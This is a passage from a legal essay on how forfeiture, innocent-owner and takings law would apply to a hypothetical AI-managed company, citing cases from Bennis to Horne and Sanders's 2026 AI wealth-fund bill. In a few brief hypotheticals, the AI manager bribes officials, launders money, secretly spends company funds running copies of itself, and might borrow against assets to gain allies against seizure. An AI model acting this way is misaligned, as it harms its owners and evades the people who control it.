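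She had received notice and a hearing, but she objected that the hearing gave her no chance to plead ignorance. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered with precedent going back to *The Palmyra* (1827), in which Justice Story treated the ship itself, a Spanish privateer, as the offender. The Federalist Society's *Forfeiting Reason*, which attacks the decision, counts at least ten appeals to long-standing practice in an eleven-page opinion. Rehnquist also held that Michigan owed Tina no compensation, because it had acquired the car lawfully through forfeiture.

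One precedent Rehnquist cited, *Dobbins's Distillery v. United States* (1878), is close to the case of an AI-run company. An owner lost property because the tenant who used it had cheated on alcohol taxes. The Court reasoned that people who entrust property to someone else bear the risk of that person's misconduct. The owners of the example company have entrusted it to software, and it is hard to see why that should put them in a better position than Dobbins.

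Owners would have a better constitutional argument if an outsider had hacked the AI manager. Michigan's highest court has said that the state cannot forfeit a car used without its owner's consent, and a hacked company is similar because the outsider is using it without consent too.

European Union law protects innocent owners more. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered the case of a driver who had tried to smuggle ancient coins into Bulgaria in his employer's lorry. It held that Bulgaria could not confiscate the lorry from an employer who had acted in good faith.

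### What Congress added

In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence to most federal civil forfeitures. Under 18 U.S.C. § 983(d), the government must first show that the property is forfeitable, and the owner must then prove innocence on the balance of probabilities.

An owner who already held the property at the time of the offence can qualify as innocent by showing either that they did not know about the offence or that, once they found out, they did everything reasonable to stop the illegal use of the property. Congress gave examples of what might count, such as promptly telling the police and withdrawing the offender's permission to use the property.

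People who acquire property after the offence face a stricter test. They must have given something of value for it and had no reasonable cause to believe that it was subject to forfeiture. A careless buyer therefore usually fails the test, even though someone who already owned the property can be careless and still count as innocent. This could matter for a listed company, whose shares change hands every day. Anyone who bought shares after newspapers reported a criminal investigation into them would struggle to show that they had no reason for suspicion.

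Whether people can get their property back depends largely on the definition of "owner". An owner must have an ownership interest in the specific property that the government wants, and the definition includes tenants, mortgage lenders and creditors with a recorded security interest. It excludes anyone with only "a general unsecured interest" in somebody else's property, as well as a nominee "who exercises no dominion or control over the property". If an innocent person owns part of the property, the judge can divide it, can sell it and pay that person their share, or can let them keep it subject to a government lien.

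Congress did not extend the defence to forfeitures under the customs, tax, and food and drug laws, or under the main statutes on sanctions and wartime trade. If prosecutors accused the example company of paying a sanctioned bank, the owners' chances could depend on which statute the prosecutors used. Under one of the excluded laws, the owners might lose their property even if they were innocent, as Tina Bennis did.

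Criminal forfeiture has separate rules for people other than the defendant. They generally have to wait until after a conviction and then show more than ignorance of the crime: either that their right to the property was better than the defendant's when the crime took place, or that they bought it later in good faith.

### Why shareholders usually cannot claim

A court decided a case about a Nigerian oil scandal on the principle that shareholders do not own their company's property. American prosecutors alleged that conspirators had bribed Nigeria's oil minister for contracts and laundered the profits, which came to more than $1.5 billion. The prosecutors sued for about $144 million in assets, including a 65-metre yacht. The company Earnshaw owned the yacht and held stakes in most of the other assets, among them apartments in New York and land in California. LightRay Capital had bought all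 of Earnshaw's stock days before the lawsuit.

LightRay gave up its claim to the yacht, which cost about $170,000 a month to maintain, and lost its claim to the rest of the property. In *United States of America v. The M/Y Galactica Star*, Judge Davis (2021) accepted that LightRay had enough at stake for constitutional standing, the legal right to bring a claim. But Congress allows a claim only from someone with "an interest in the seized property", and Davis held that even a company's sole shareholder has no such interest in its assets.

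LightRay had raised the innocent-owner defence too late, and Davis thought it would have failed anyway, because a shareholder has only a general unsecured interest in what the company owns. He also thought this was fair, because LightRay had kept Earnshaw as a separate company to get the advantages of separation and could not ignore that separation when it became inconvenient. Similarly, the example company's pension funds don't have to pay the company's debts, and in return they can't claim its bank balance.

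An earlier case was slightly more favorable to shareholders. Laura Avila-Barraza was the sole shareholder of LaOstriches, a company that held money she said she had inherited from her murdered husband. Prosecutors said the money was laundered drug money. In *United States of America v. $11,071,188.64 in United States Currency*, Judge Loken (2016) agreed with the trial judge that she was not an "owner" and could not plead her own innocence. But he held that she could make the government prove its case against the money. The issue was whether "the funds themselves are innocent", and she had the greatest financial stake in the answer. The ruling didn't help her, because she had not disputed the evidence that the money came from crime.

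The two appeals courts therefore disagree about whether a shareholder can take part at all. Davis would have dismissed Avila-Barraza's claim at the start. Loken might let the example company's founder contest the link between the company's money and a crime. But he relied on Avila-Barraza being the only shareholder, so a fund with 2% of the stock might not get the same treatment.

LaOstriches had also made its own claim, which is normally a shareholder's best protection. The trial judge threw it out because the company's secretary and treasurer, Avila-Barraza's sister and father, ignored three orders to give evidence. The company argued that they were officers in name only and knew nothing about the business. Loken replied that their evidence was relevant even if, or perhaps especially if, they knew nothing. Directors of an AI-run company who approve whatever the software recommends might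 try the same excuse. If they don't appear and answer questions under oath, the company could lose its claim, leaving its shareholders with little protection.

European shareholders face a similar obstacle. Since *Agrotexim v. Greece* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights has generally refused to hear shareholders' complaints about a company's property unless the company can't bring the complaint itself.

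### When shareholders kept their part

American shareholders did better in a wartime case, even though the US government accused their company of serving Nazi Germany. Beginning in 1942, the government seized the American assets of Interhandel, a Swiss company. The assets, mostly stock in General Aniline & Film, were worth more than $100 million. The government alleged that the people who controlled Interhandel were hiding German ownership. Some American shareholders conceded this but wanted their share of the assets back. They feared that the company's managers would settle for too little and share the proceeds with the guilty shareholders.

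The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kaufman v. Societe Internationale* (1952) gave innocent shareholders the right to join a lawsuit over their company's seized assets and protected their interest in proportion to their shares. Justice Black admitted that an innocent stockholder "may not have title to corporate assets", but he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let anyone who was not an enemy recover an interest in seized property. He found no sign that Congress wanted to punish some shareholders for the guilt of others.

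Justice Reed's dissent anticipated *Galactica Star*. He argued that shareholders accept the risk of what their company does, and that a company that breaks competition law can lose its last cent in damages even if some shareholders protested against the illegal conduct.

The example company's shareholders could base an argument on *Kaufman*. The Trading with the Enemy Act and the modern forfeiture statute both refer to an "interest" in property, and Black read the word broadly enough to cover shareholders. Davis read it narrowly without discussing *Kaufman*. But the modern statute's definition of an innocent owner requires an interest in the specific property, and the statute Black interpreted had no such definition. Congress would probably have to change the law for shareholders to get the *Kaufman* rule.

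Even under that rule, innocent shareholders might recover their share of the property but be unable to keep the company together. According to Judge Danaher's opinion in *Kaufman v. Brownell* (1957), 1,768 shareholders with 15.439% of the General Aniline stock were still pursuing claims fifteen years after the seizure. They tried and failed to stop the government from selling most of the seized stock. Danaher approved a sale of 75% and thought it was enough to hold back the other 25% for their claims.

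The example company's public shareholders could claim, on the same terms, 60% of whatever the business was worth after the seizure. Their share would be worth $12 billion if the government kept the AI manager and $3.6 billion if it installed a replacement. The government would control the company in both cases.

### Whether the company can plead innocence

A company can be an innocent owner if a court does not treat an insider's knowledge as the company's. In 1991, officers found about 95 marijuana plants on 136 acres in Georgia that belonged to Dyer's Trout Farms. They found a few more next to the home of William Dyer, the company's president, who owned 68% of the stock. His two brothers owned the rest and knew nothing about the plants. The trial judge decided that William had so much control over the company that his knowledge counted as the company's, and ordered the land forfeited.

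In *United States v. Route 2, Box 472, 136 Acres More or Less* (1995), Judge Clark reversed the decision and held that a court should attribute an officer's knowledge to the company only if the officer was doing the company's work and meant to benefit the company. The size of the officer's shareholding didn't matter. Dyer's job was to sell fish, and the company earned nothing from the marijuana. Clark contrasted this with the case of a New York apartment building where the superintendent took bribes from drug dealers and charged them exorbitant rents. That company lost its building because its president knew about the dealing and the company profited from it.

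Clark was applying an older drug-forfeiture statute, but his test comes from general company law and probably survives under the 2000 rules. It suits an AI-run company badly, because an AI manager has no private ventures in which to commit crimes. If it bribes a customs official or launders a client's money, it is probably doing so as part of its job, to raise the company's profits. A court that treated the AI manager like a company officer would therefore attribute nearly all of its offences to the company.

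The company's lawyers would argue that the AI manager is an instrument rather than an officer, and that an instrument doesn't know anything. On that view, the company didn't know about the bribe unless a director or employee did. This is a respectable reading of the law, but it would reward companies for giving their riskiest work to software, and judges would look for a way around it. They might treat whatever is in the company's records as something the company knows. In a 1987 case about a bank, a federal appeals court approved the idea that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Adding the contents of the company's logs would go further, and no court appears to have done that for an AI manager.

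Prosecutors might be able to avoid the question of what software can know. If the disputed money came into the company's account from a client's fraud, the company acquired it after the offence and would have to pass the stricter test for later buyers. The judge would ask whether the company had reasonable cause for suspicion, and could answer by looking at the warning signs in its files.

The company has its strongest case if the AI manager cheated it. If the software secretly spent company money on running copies of itself elsewhere, the company would be a victim, and the trout farm decision would support its claim. The owners would have a weaker defence if the AI manager had committed crimes to make them rich.

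Clark also wrote that the defence fails when the company is a sham, such as one that is a person's alter ego, exists to serve a criminal business, or holds title merely to protect someone's assets. The sister companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, which take over assets to keep them from regulators, fit the last description fairly well. Prosecutors would find it much harder to call the example company a sham, because it has real customers and public shareholders.

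### Owners who avoid knowing

People who own an AI-run company can easily stay ignorant of what it does by letting the software handle everything. If they owned the property at the time of the offence, the test Congress set is only whether they knew about the offence, so laziness alone does not make them guilty. But courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

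A founder who finds the reports dull would pass that test, but one who suspected illegal payments and told the AI manager to leave them out of its summaries would fail it. Two people can reach such an understanding in conversation and leave no evidence, but an instruction to an AI manager will usually be logged.

An owner who learns of an offence has to act to keep this defence. For an AI-run company, the obvious way to withdraw permission is to take away the AI manager's authority over the property. If the directors replace the AI manager altogether, they may save the company's assets but lose most of its value. A milder response might be enough, because Congress also accepts reasonable steps that the owner takes in consultation with the police. For example, the directors could report the payments and require a human signature on every transfer. But an owner who leaves the AI manager's powers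 untouched will have trouble claiming to have done everything reasonable.

### Arguing about the amount

A company that can't prove its innocence can still argue that the forfeiture is excessive. Under section 983(g), the judge compares the forfeiture with the gravity of the offence and must reduce it if it is grossly disproportionate. The company has to prove the disproportion at a hearing without a jury. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in undeclared cash. The Supreme Court held that the government could not take all of it for a reporting offence that carried a maximum fine of $5,000 under the sentencing guidelines.

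The government would struggle to justify taking a $20 billion business over one illegal payment of $30 million. Courts are much less sympathetic to owners when the government wants the profits of a crime, since losing those only puts the offender back where they started. The limit on disproportionate forfeiture probably protects the example company's survival better than the innocent-owner defence does, as long as most of its business is honest.

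### Customers and creditors

Kyle Goodwin filmed high school sports in Ohio and stored his videos with Megaupload. He had done nothing wrong, but he lost access to months of work when US authorities shut the site down in 2012. With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he went to federal court to get his files back.

*Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012) argued that the U.S. government did not have the files Goodwin had stored with Megaupload. Investigators had copied some of the data on the 1,103 servers Megaupload leased from a hosting company called Carpathia, but they left after about a week and took no servers. Copying everything would have taken around 22,000 hours of work. The government had frozen Megaupload's money, which ended the service, but the response argued that Goodwin had no claim to that money and could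 sue Megaupload or Carpathia if he had lost business. It added that people with an interest in forfeitable property would in any case have to wait until after a conviction.

At a later hearing, prosecutors said that users like Goodwin should be treated as "unsecured creditors", according to TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Judge To Issue Order On Return Of User Data "Shortly"*. By 2017 his files were on disconnected servers in a warehouse, according to the EFF, and FindLaw reported that the servers' new owner wanted a court order or payment for years of storage. Goodwin asked an appeals court to make the trial judge rule on his request, which had been pending for about five years. TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won't Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back* reports that the court refused.

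The example company's 50,000 business customers could end up in Goodwin's position even if the government seized nothing of theirs. If a freeze left the company unable to pay for its servers, the customers would still legally own their files, but the machines storing those files would be off.

Lenders can protect themselves better if they act in advance. A bank with a recorded security interest in the company's accounts counts as an owner and can plead innocence. Unsecured lenders can't, and neither can suppliers with unpaid invoices or employees with unpaid wages. In a 2007 case that the government cited against Goodwin, an appeals court accepted that an unsecured creditor might have no judicial remedy in a criminal forfeiture. An AI manager that wanted allies in a forfeiture case would therefore have a reason to borrow against the company's assets, although the lender would care about getting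 its loan repaid, not about keeping the AI manager.

People without a legal claim can ask the Attorney General for remission, which means returning forfeited property or using it to compensate victims. Nobody is entitled to remission, and judges rarely review a refusal. Justice Department rules exclude general creditors unless they qualify another way, such as by being victims of the crime.

A company can sometimes negotiate better terms for its customers. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International pleaded guilty and forfeited its American assets, the plea agreement sent half of them to a fund for innocent depositors and creditors (*United States v. BCCI Holdings (Luxembourg), SA*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1997). A similar agreement could suit both sides in the example company's case, because customers would get refunds and prosecutors would face fewer angry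 people. But it requires a guilty plea, and by then nobody is defending the company's right to keep the money.

### Five people with something to lose

Suppose the example company's AI manager laundered money for a client and no director knew. Prosecutors want the $1 billion in the company's accounts and are considering going after individual shareholdings too. The table adds a few invented details, including a version in which a paid figurehead holds the founder's 40%. Each person's loss is their proportionate share of the $1 billion and excludes any further fall in the value of the business.

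| Person | Prosecutors take the company's $1 billion | Prosecutors try to take the person's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund with 5% | No innocent-owner defence; loses $50 million | Keeps them |
| Passive founder with 40% | No innocent-owner defence; loses $400 million | Probably keeps them |
| Figurehead paid to hold 40% | No innocent-owner defence | Probably loses them |
| Employee with $200,000 in shares | No innocent-owner defence; loses $10,000 | Keeps them, unless the employee knew and did nothing |
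| Customer who prepaid $60,000 | No claim to the money; can sue the company | Has no shares |

A pension fund that bought its shares on an exchange with its members' contributions hardly needs the innocent-owner defence to keep them. Prosecutors would first have to connect the shares to the crime, and such a purchase gives them no basis for doing so. A government could not realistically acquire the company by forfeiting the public's shares one holder at a time. It would have to seize the company's assets, and the fund's innocence would not protect those.

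The founder has to prove control of the shares, to avoid being called a nominee, and ignorance of the money laundering, to count as an innocent owner. A founder can do both, since controlling the shares doesn't require knowing about the laundering. To show control, it is enough that the founder can vote the shares, sell them and keep the dividends. A founder who has given the AI manager a permanent right to vote the shares and can't sell them without its approval would be at much greater risk of being called a nominee.

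The figurehead gets $100,000 a year to hold the shares, signs whatever the AI manager sends and passes on the dividends as instructed. The exclusion of nominees depends on whether they have control, so a court can apply it without first finding another owner. This holds even if a lawyer argues that the figurehead must be the real owner because software can't own anything and no other human is involved. If no other human comes forward, the AI manager's inability to own property makes the seizure easier, because nobody with a valid claim is left to oppose the government.

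The employee's position depends on their job. An engineer who never saw the payments is as innocent as the pension fund. An engineer who noticed them could not have switched off the AI manager without help, but could have told the police, and a prompt report would probably be enough to show innocence. A warning sent only to the AI manager would be much weaker evidence. Any unpaid wages are a separate, unsecured claim.

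The customer paid $60,000 for a year of services and now has only the company's promise to provide them. The money became the company's when it arrived, so the customer cannot claim any of the frozen $1 billion as an owner. That might be different if the company had held the $60,000 for the customer in a separate trust account. The customer would then have an ownership interest in a specific sum and could plead innocence, which the pension fund could not do despite holding $1 billion in shares.

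## Takings: when the government must pay, and how much

Even if nobody has committed an offence, a government can take an AI-run company against its owners' will, as long as it pays the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires. The example company's owners would ask for $20 billion. The government would offer $6 billion or less, and it might pay nothing if it persuaded a court that it had only taxed or regulated the company.

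### Takings, forfeitures, taxes and safety rules

Unlike a forfeiture, a taking doesn't depend on an offence, and the government has to pay for what it acquires. A tax takes money without compensation, but it usually falls on a whole class of people, who can choose how to raise the money. A safety regulation restricts what owners can do with property they keep, and they normally bear the loss themselves.

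To end the AI manager's control, Congress could transfer the example company's shares to the Treasury, which would be a taking and might cost $20 billion. It could instead forbid AI systems to manage large companies, which would reduce the company's value by $14 billion but might cost the Treasury nothing.

### Outright appropriation

Under a farm program from the 1930s, a committee could order raisin growers to hand over part of their crop for free, to keep the market stable. It demanded 47% of the crop in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the trucks the government sent. The government fined them the raisins' market value of $483,843.53 plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

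The Hornes won in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government has a "categorical duty" to pay when it takes personal property, just as when it takes land. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program took the raisins. The program was still a taking even though growers might get some of the money when the committee sold the raisins, and even though they could have avoided the program by growing something else.

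Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might cost them just as much without being this kind of taking. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter on this point, had trouble seeing why anyone would prefer a limit that left growers with nothing for the surplus. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that a state can go further and ban property it considers dangerous, such as heroin.

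The example company's bank balance, servers and shares are all personal property. Except in an emergency, a government that took any of them would owe the owners compensation, however good its reasons. Promising them part of the future profits would not remove that obligation.

### Regulation and the Penn Central factors

A ban on AI managers would leave all of that property with its owners, so they would have to argue that the ban was as bad as a taking. Most such arguments turn on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it and the city refused. The owner lost. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, sets out how courts approach these claims. A rule that eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property is a taking automatically. For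 anything less, courts consider:

1. how far the rule reduced the property's economic value;
2. whether it interfered with reasonable expectations on which people had invested;
3. whether it had the character of a classic compulsory purchase, a factor whose meaning Musser calls "often mysterious".

The automatic rule would not help the example company, because the company would still be worth $6 billion under a replacement manager. Owners have also lost cases over losses greater than the company's 70%. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's estimate, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

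The second factor depends on when people bought their shares. Someone who invested before any legislature had considered the matter has a fair complaint, but someone who bought after Ohio legislators proposed to void the appointment of AI managers took a known risk. On the third factor, a law covering every large company looks like ordinary regulation, while one that named the example company and steered its customers to a state-owned rival would look much more like a compulsory purchase. The owners would probably lose a case against a general ban.

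### A price, and rarely a veto

Even when the government has plainly taken something, the owner can seldom stop it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use the company's secret pesticide data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that using data Monsanto had submitted while the statute promised secrecy could be a taking. But it would not block the law, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act.

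*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) made it easier to sue but did not change this. A Pennsylvania township had ordered Rose Mary Knick to let the public visit a small graveyard on her farm. Five justices held that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, so she could go straight to federal court. Roberts, who wrote the opinion, added that judges still have no reason to halt a taking if the owner can get compensation later.

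Owners can sometimes keep their property or get it back, rather than settle for compensation. The Tucker Act covers only takings that the law authorises, so a president who seized the example company without authority might have to return it, as happened with the steel mills in 1952. A court can also strike down a law that provides no way to claim compensation. According to Musser, this is why a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. The Hornes kept their raisins by refusing to hand them over and then fighting the fine. The example company's directors could likewise refuse to hand over the passwords to its servers, but they couldn't withhold its cash, because its banks would obey the order.

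### Whether the price can stop a seizure

Defenders of the company can reply that a high enough price would, in practice, prevent the government from taking it. Congress would have to pass a law authorizing the purchase and appropriate $20 billion, and the company's allies could fight both votes. Buying the company would be even harder for a state, since $20 billion is more than twice Delaware's annual operating budget.

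This argument is good before a seizure but much weaker after one. Congress has created a permanent Judgment Fund that pays court awards against the United States without a new vote. If a statute let officials take companies like this one and set no limit on the cost, they could take the company now and leave a court to decide the compensation later. The Hornes' case lasted more than a decade, so the officials might have left office by the time the award was due.

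A high price does not protect the AI manager from a government willing to pay it, because officials can switch the software off the day after they take over.

### How much the AI manager adds to the price

Just compensation normally means market value at the time of the taking. The owners of a listed company would start with the share price and ask for $20 billion. The government's lawyers would answer that $14 billion of this value comes from an AI manager the government considers dangerous, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for that part.

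The most useful precedent concerns the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which the US Army took over in November 1942 and ran for military personnel. The family that owned it had to suspend service to its customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider the customers the business had lost.

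In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government had to pay a laundry's owners for whatever its customer relationships would have been worth to a buyer, as well as for the plant. Justice Frankfurter's majority opinion limited compensation to value that can pass from one owner to another. Good management counts only if the business would keep benefiting from it under new managers, and he thought that benefit would gradually fade.

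A buyer pays less for a company that depends on a talented human chief executive, who can resign when the company changes hands. An AI manager can stay if the company owns it or holds a licence that a buyer could take over. In that case, a buyer would pay $20 billion for the example company, and the owners could recover the full amount. If a developer rents the AI to the company and can cancel when ownership changes, a careful buyer would pay closer to $6 billion, plus something for customers on long contracts. The licence terms could therefore change the owners' compensation by up to about $14 billion.

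The government would not reduce the compensation it owes by pointing out that it planned to switch off the AI manager and would end up with a $6 billion business, because the test, which Frankfurter repeated from Justice Holmes, is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained".

The government would pay much less if it outlawed AI managers first. A buyer won't pay for profits that nobody can lawfully earn, so after a general ban the company's market value would be $6 billion. But the timing could look suspicious. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking itself. If officials banned only this company's AI manager and bought the company a month later, a judge would probably disregard the ban.

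Investors' fears of a general ban would also lower the price. If they saw a 25% chance of one, the company would trade at about $16.5 billion (75% of $20 billion plus 25% of $6 billion).

| What the government does | What it would probably owe |
|---|---|
| Takes the company while AI managers are legal | $20 billion |
| Takes it when investors see a 25% chance of a general ban | $16.5 billion |
| Bans AI managers everywhere and leaves the company alone | Nothing |
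| Bans AI managers everywhere, then takes the company | $6 billion |
| Bans only this company's AI manager, then takes the company | $20 billion |
| Takes only the servers and offices | The price of the servers and offices |

These amounts assume that the AI manager would pass to a buyer. The last row follows from another part of the laundry decision. When the government takes only a building and the owner can move the business elsewhere, the owner keeps the going-concern value and the government pays nothing for it. An AI-run company that could rent computing power from another provider the same day would be in that position.

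So a state must pay for the profits the AI manager generates if it merely considers the manager dangerous, but not if it has lawfully banned AI managers. A legislature that can pass such a ban has little reason to buy the company unless it wants to own the business.

### Running the company for a few years

A government might take control of a company temporarily and later return it. On May 1, 1943, the US government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It required every mine to fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!", and it made the mines' managers government agents. Pewee Coal, a small operator, lost $36,128.96 before the government returned its mine in October. The trial court attributed $2,241.26 of that loss to the government, mostly because of a wage increase the government had ordered.

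The Supreme Court upheld that award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but no single rule won a majority. Justice Black and three colleagues thought that a government running a business is its proprietor, so it takes the profits and bears the losses. Justice Reed cast the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the government should pay only for losses it causes. He worried about the cost of temporarily seizing railroads that had been losing money for years.

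Suppose officials ran the example company with a replacement manager for two years, and it went from earning $1 billion a year to losing $100 million a year. On either view, the government would have to bear the $200 million loss because its change of manager had caused it. The owners could also claim rent, which might come to about $2 billion if it matched the profit they would have made.

But the owners could get back a company worth $6 billion instead of $20 billion. In the laundry case, the Court refused to award the fall in market value during the Army's occupation, and allowed only rent, unusual damage and the temporary loss of customers. The owners' best argument would be about damage. If officials had deleted the AI manager, a lawyer could compare it to a machine that the Army had smashed. If officials had only switched it off, the owners could switch it on again and would have trouble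 proving a permanent loss.

### Companies that were failing anyway

Shareholders have received nothing in two well-known cases where the government took over a financial company. Both companies had been close to collapse.

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, replaced its chief executive, and demanded 79.9% of its equity. AIG's directors agreed because they thought the alternative was bankruptcy, and the shareholders never got a vote. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued on behalf of itself and about 275,000 others.

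After a 37-day trial, Judge Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015) that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand equity in AIG. The government's own outside lawyers had written during the takeover that it was "on thin ice and they know it". Because the demand was unauthorised, Wheeler treated it not as a taking but as an illegal exaction, in which the government obtains property in violation of a statute. He still awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have owned "100 percent of nothing". Wheeler was unhappy with this result because it meant that a government rescuing a company could impose almost any terms it liked.

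Two years later the shareholders lost even their finding of illegality. In *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), Chief Judge Prost of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the claims over the equity belonged to AIG alone, and AIG's board had already refused to sue. The government had sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

The British bank Northern Rock could not borrow enough to keep going in 2007, and its depositors withdrew £4.45 billion over three days. The Bank of England kept it running with loans, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. The shares had been trading at 90 pence, which made the bank worth about £379 million. Parliament told the valuer to assume that all state support had ended and that the bank was insolvent and no longer a going concern. On those assumptions, he decided that the shareholders, including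 some 150,000 small ones, should get nothing.

The shareholders complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously rejected their complaint in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). The European Convention does not guarantee full market value, but a state should normally pay an amount reasonably related to what the property is worth, and can pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. The judges thought Parliament could refuse to pay shareholders for value that public loans had created, since paying might encourage other banks to take risks and expect a rescue. *Right property and bank nationalizations* criticises the court for deferring completely to the state and for treating small savers like investment funds.

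The example company is profitable and owes the state nothing, so its owners could distinguish both cases. Their case would be weaker if a freeze came first, because a company that can't pay its bills might accept a government loan on AIG's terms, and its shareholders would then have to prove that it would have survived without the loan. They could reply that the government had caused the emergency, an argument AIG's shareholders could not make so easily.

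Who can sue is a more serious problem. If the government took existing shares from a pension fund, the fund could claim compensation for them. But if it made the company issue new shares, as it did with AIG, the claim would probably belong to the company, and directors the government had chosen might decide not to bring it.

European governments could also copy the Northern Rock method and tell a valuer to assume that the AI manager was switched off, which would give the owners $6 billion. The owners could argue that the state had not created the other $14 billion of market value, but the Strasbourg court gives governments wide latitude over economic policy and might accept 30% of market value as a reasonable amount.

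### The Sanders plan

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the government half-owner of the largest American AI companies and pay their shareholders nothing. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth.

The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. It would apply to businesses with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have to split them off within 90 days. The shares would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who would use the shares' voting rights to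 block decisions they thought harmful. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

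The bill covers companies based on what they sell, regardless of who manages them, so an AI-run furniture shop would be exempt. The example company would qualify if its customers buy AI services from it, and the fund would then own $10 billion of it. The public shareholders' stake would fall from $12 billion to $6 billion, and the founder's from $8 billion to $4 billion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the bill would dilute the shares held by the pension funds and retirement accounts of the ordinary Americans it is supposed to help.

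The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan to take half of the firms' stock is an uncompensated taking. He reasons that stock is private property, and that taking half of it is still a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on her roof. Somin admits that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but thinks this plan is clearly a taking because one of its main aims is control. If the word "tax" were enough, he says, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

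Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the idea, defend it as a tax. They point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that nothing requires a government to collect taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restock the oyster beds of the Chesapeake Bay. The professors see company shares, like oyster shells, as an ordinary article of commerce. They also want the public to have a say in how AI companies behave, and regard that as a proper purpose for a tax.

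The raisin decision is bad for their argument. The government relied on the same oyster case there, and Roberts rejected the comparison because the oysters had belonged to the state, while raisins are "the fruit of the growers' labor". Shares in an AI company look more like raisins. Sanders's point about collective knowledge could be read as an attempt to liken the shares to oysters, but the public does not legally own the books and conversations that developers used for training. The raisin committee also took 47% of a crop, which is close to the 50% in the bill.

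The professors' best reply is that the raisin program was not a tax, and that courts hardly ever treat a tax as a taking. A 50% cash tax on the value of the shares would be harder to attack as a taking, but it could violate a separate constitutional rule that Congress must apportion direct taxes among the states by population. It would also leave the votes with the shareholders, and the votes are half the purpose of the plan.

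If Somin is right, the government would owe about $7 trillion in compensation, roughly what it spends in a year, and the plan would make no sense. The duty to pay that much would work as a veto, but it might not work in time. The Anti-Injunction Act bars most lawsuits that try to stop the collection of a tax in advance, and in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Supreme Court held that whether the Act applies depends on whether Congress calls the measure a tax, though the measure's constitutionality does not. Companies might therefore have to hand over the shares first and sue to get them back. And since Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that companies issue new shares, individual shareholders could face the same obstacle as AIG's, leaving the decision to sue to boards on which the public fund had seats.

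A government that wants equity without a takings dispute can negotiate for it. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) count more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration has acquired or sought stakes since 2025. They doubt that such deals are truly voluntary when the same government awards contracts and enforces competition law. But a company that has signed an agreement will find it harder to prove a taking.

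In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah doubts that the bill would raise much revenue, because AI companies rarely pay dividends and the government would have to sell its shares to raise money. He sees control as the main benefit and prefers a "golden share", a single share with special powers over the company's decisions. For officials worried about an AI manager, a golden share would be far cheaper than half the stock, and the owners' loss would be much harder to measure.

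### Whether model weights are property

The most valuable asset of an AI-run company may be the AI manager's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A government could copy them in a few hours without taking the company's shares, servers or cash.

Musser thinks the weights can be protected as trade secrets and probably in no other way. Copyright requires a human author, and patents do not cover abstract ideas. Since *Monsanto*, trade secrets have counted as private property under the Takings Clause, but an owner loses the right completely once the secret is public.

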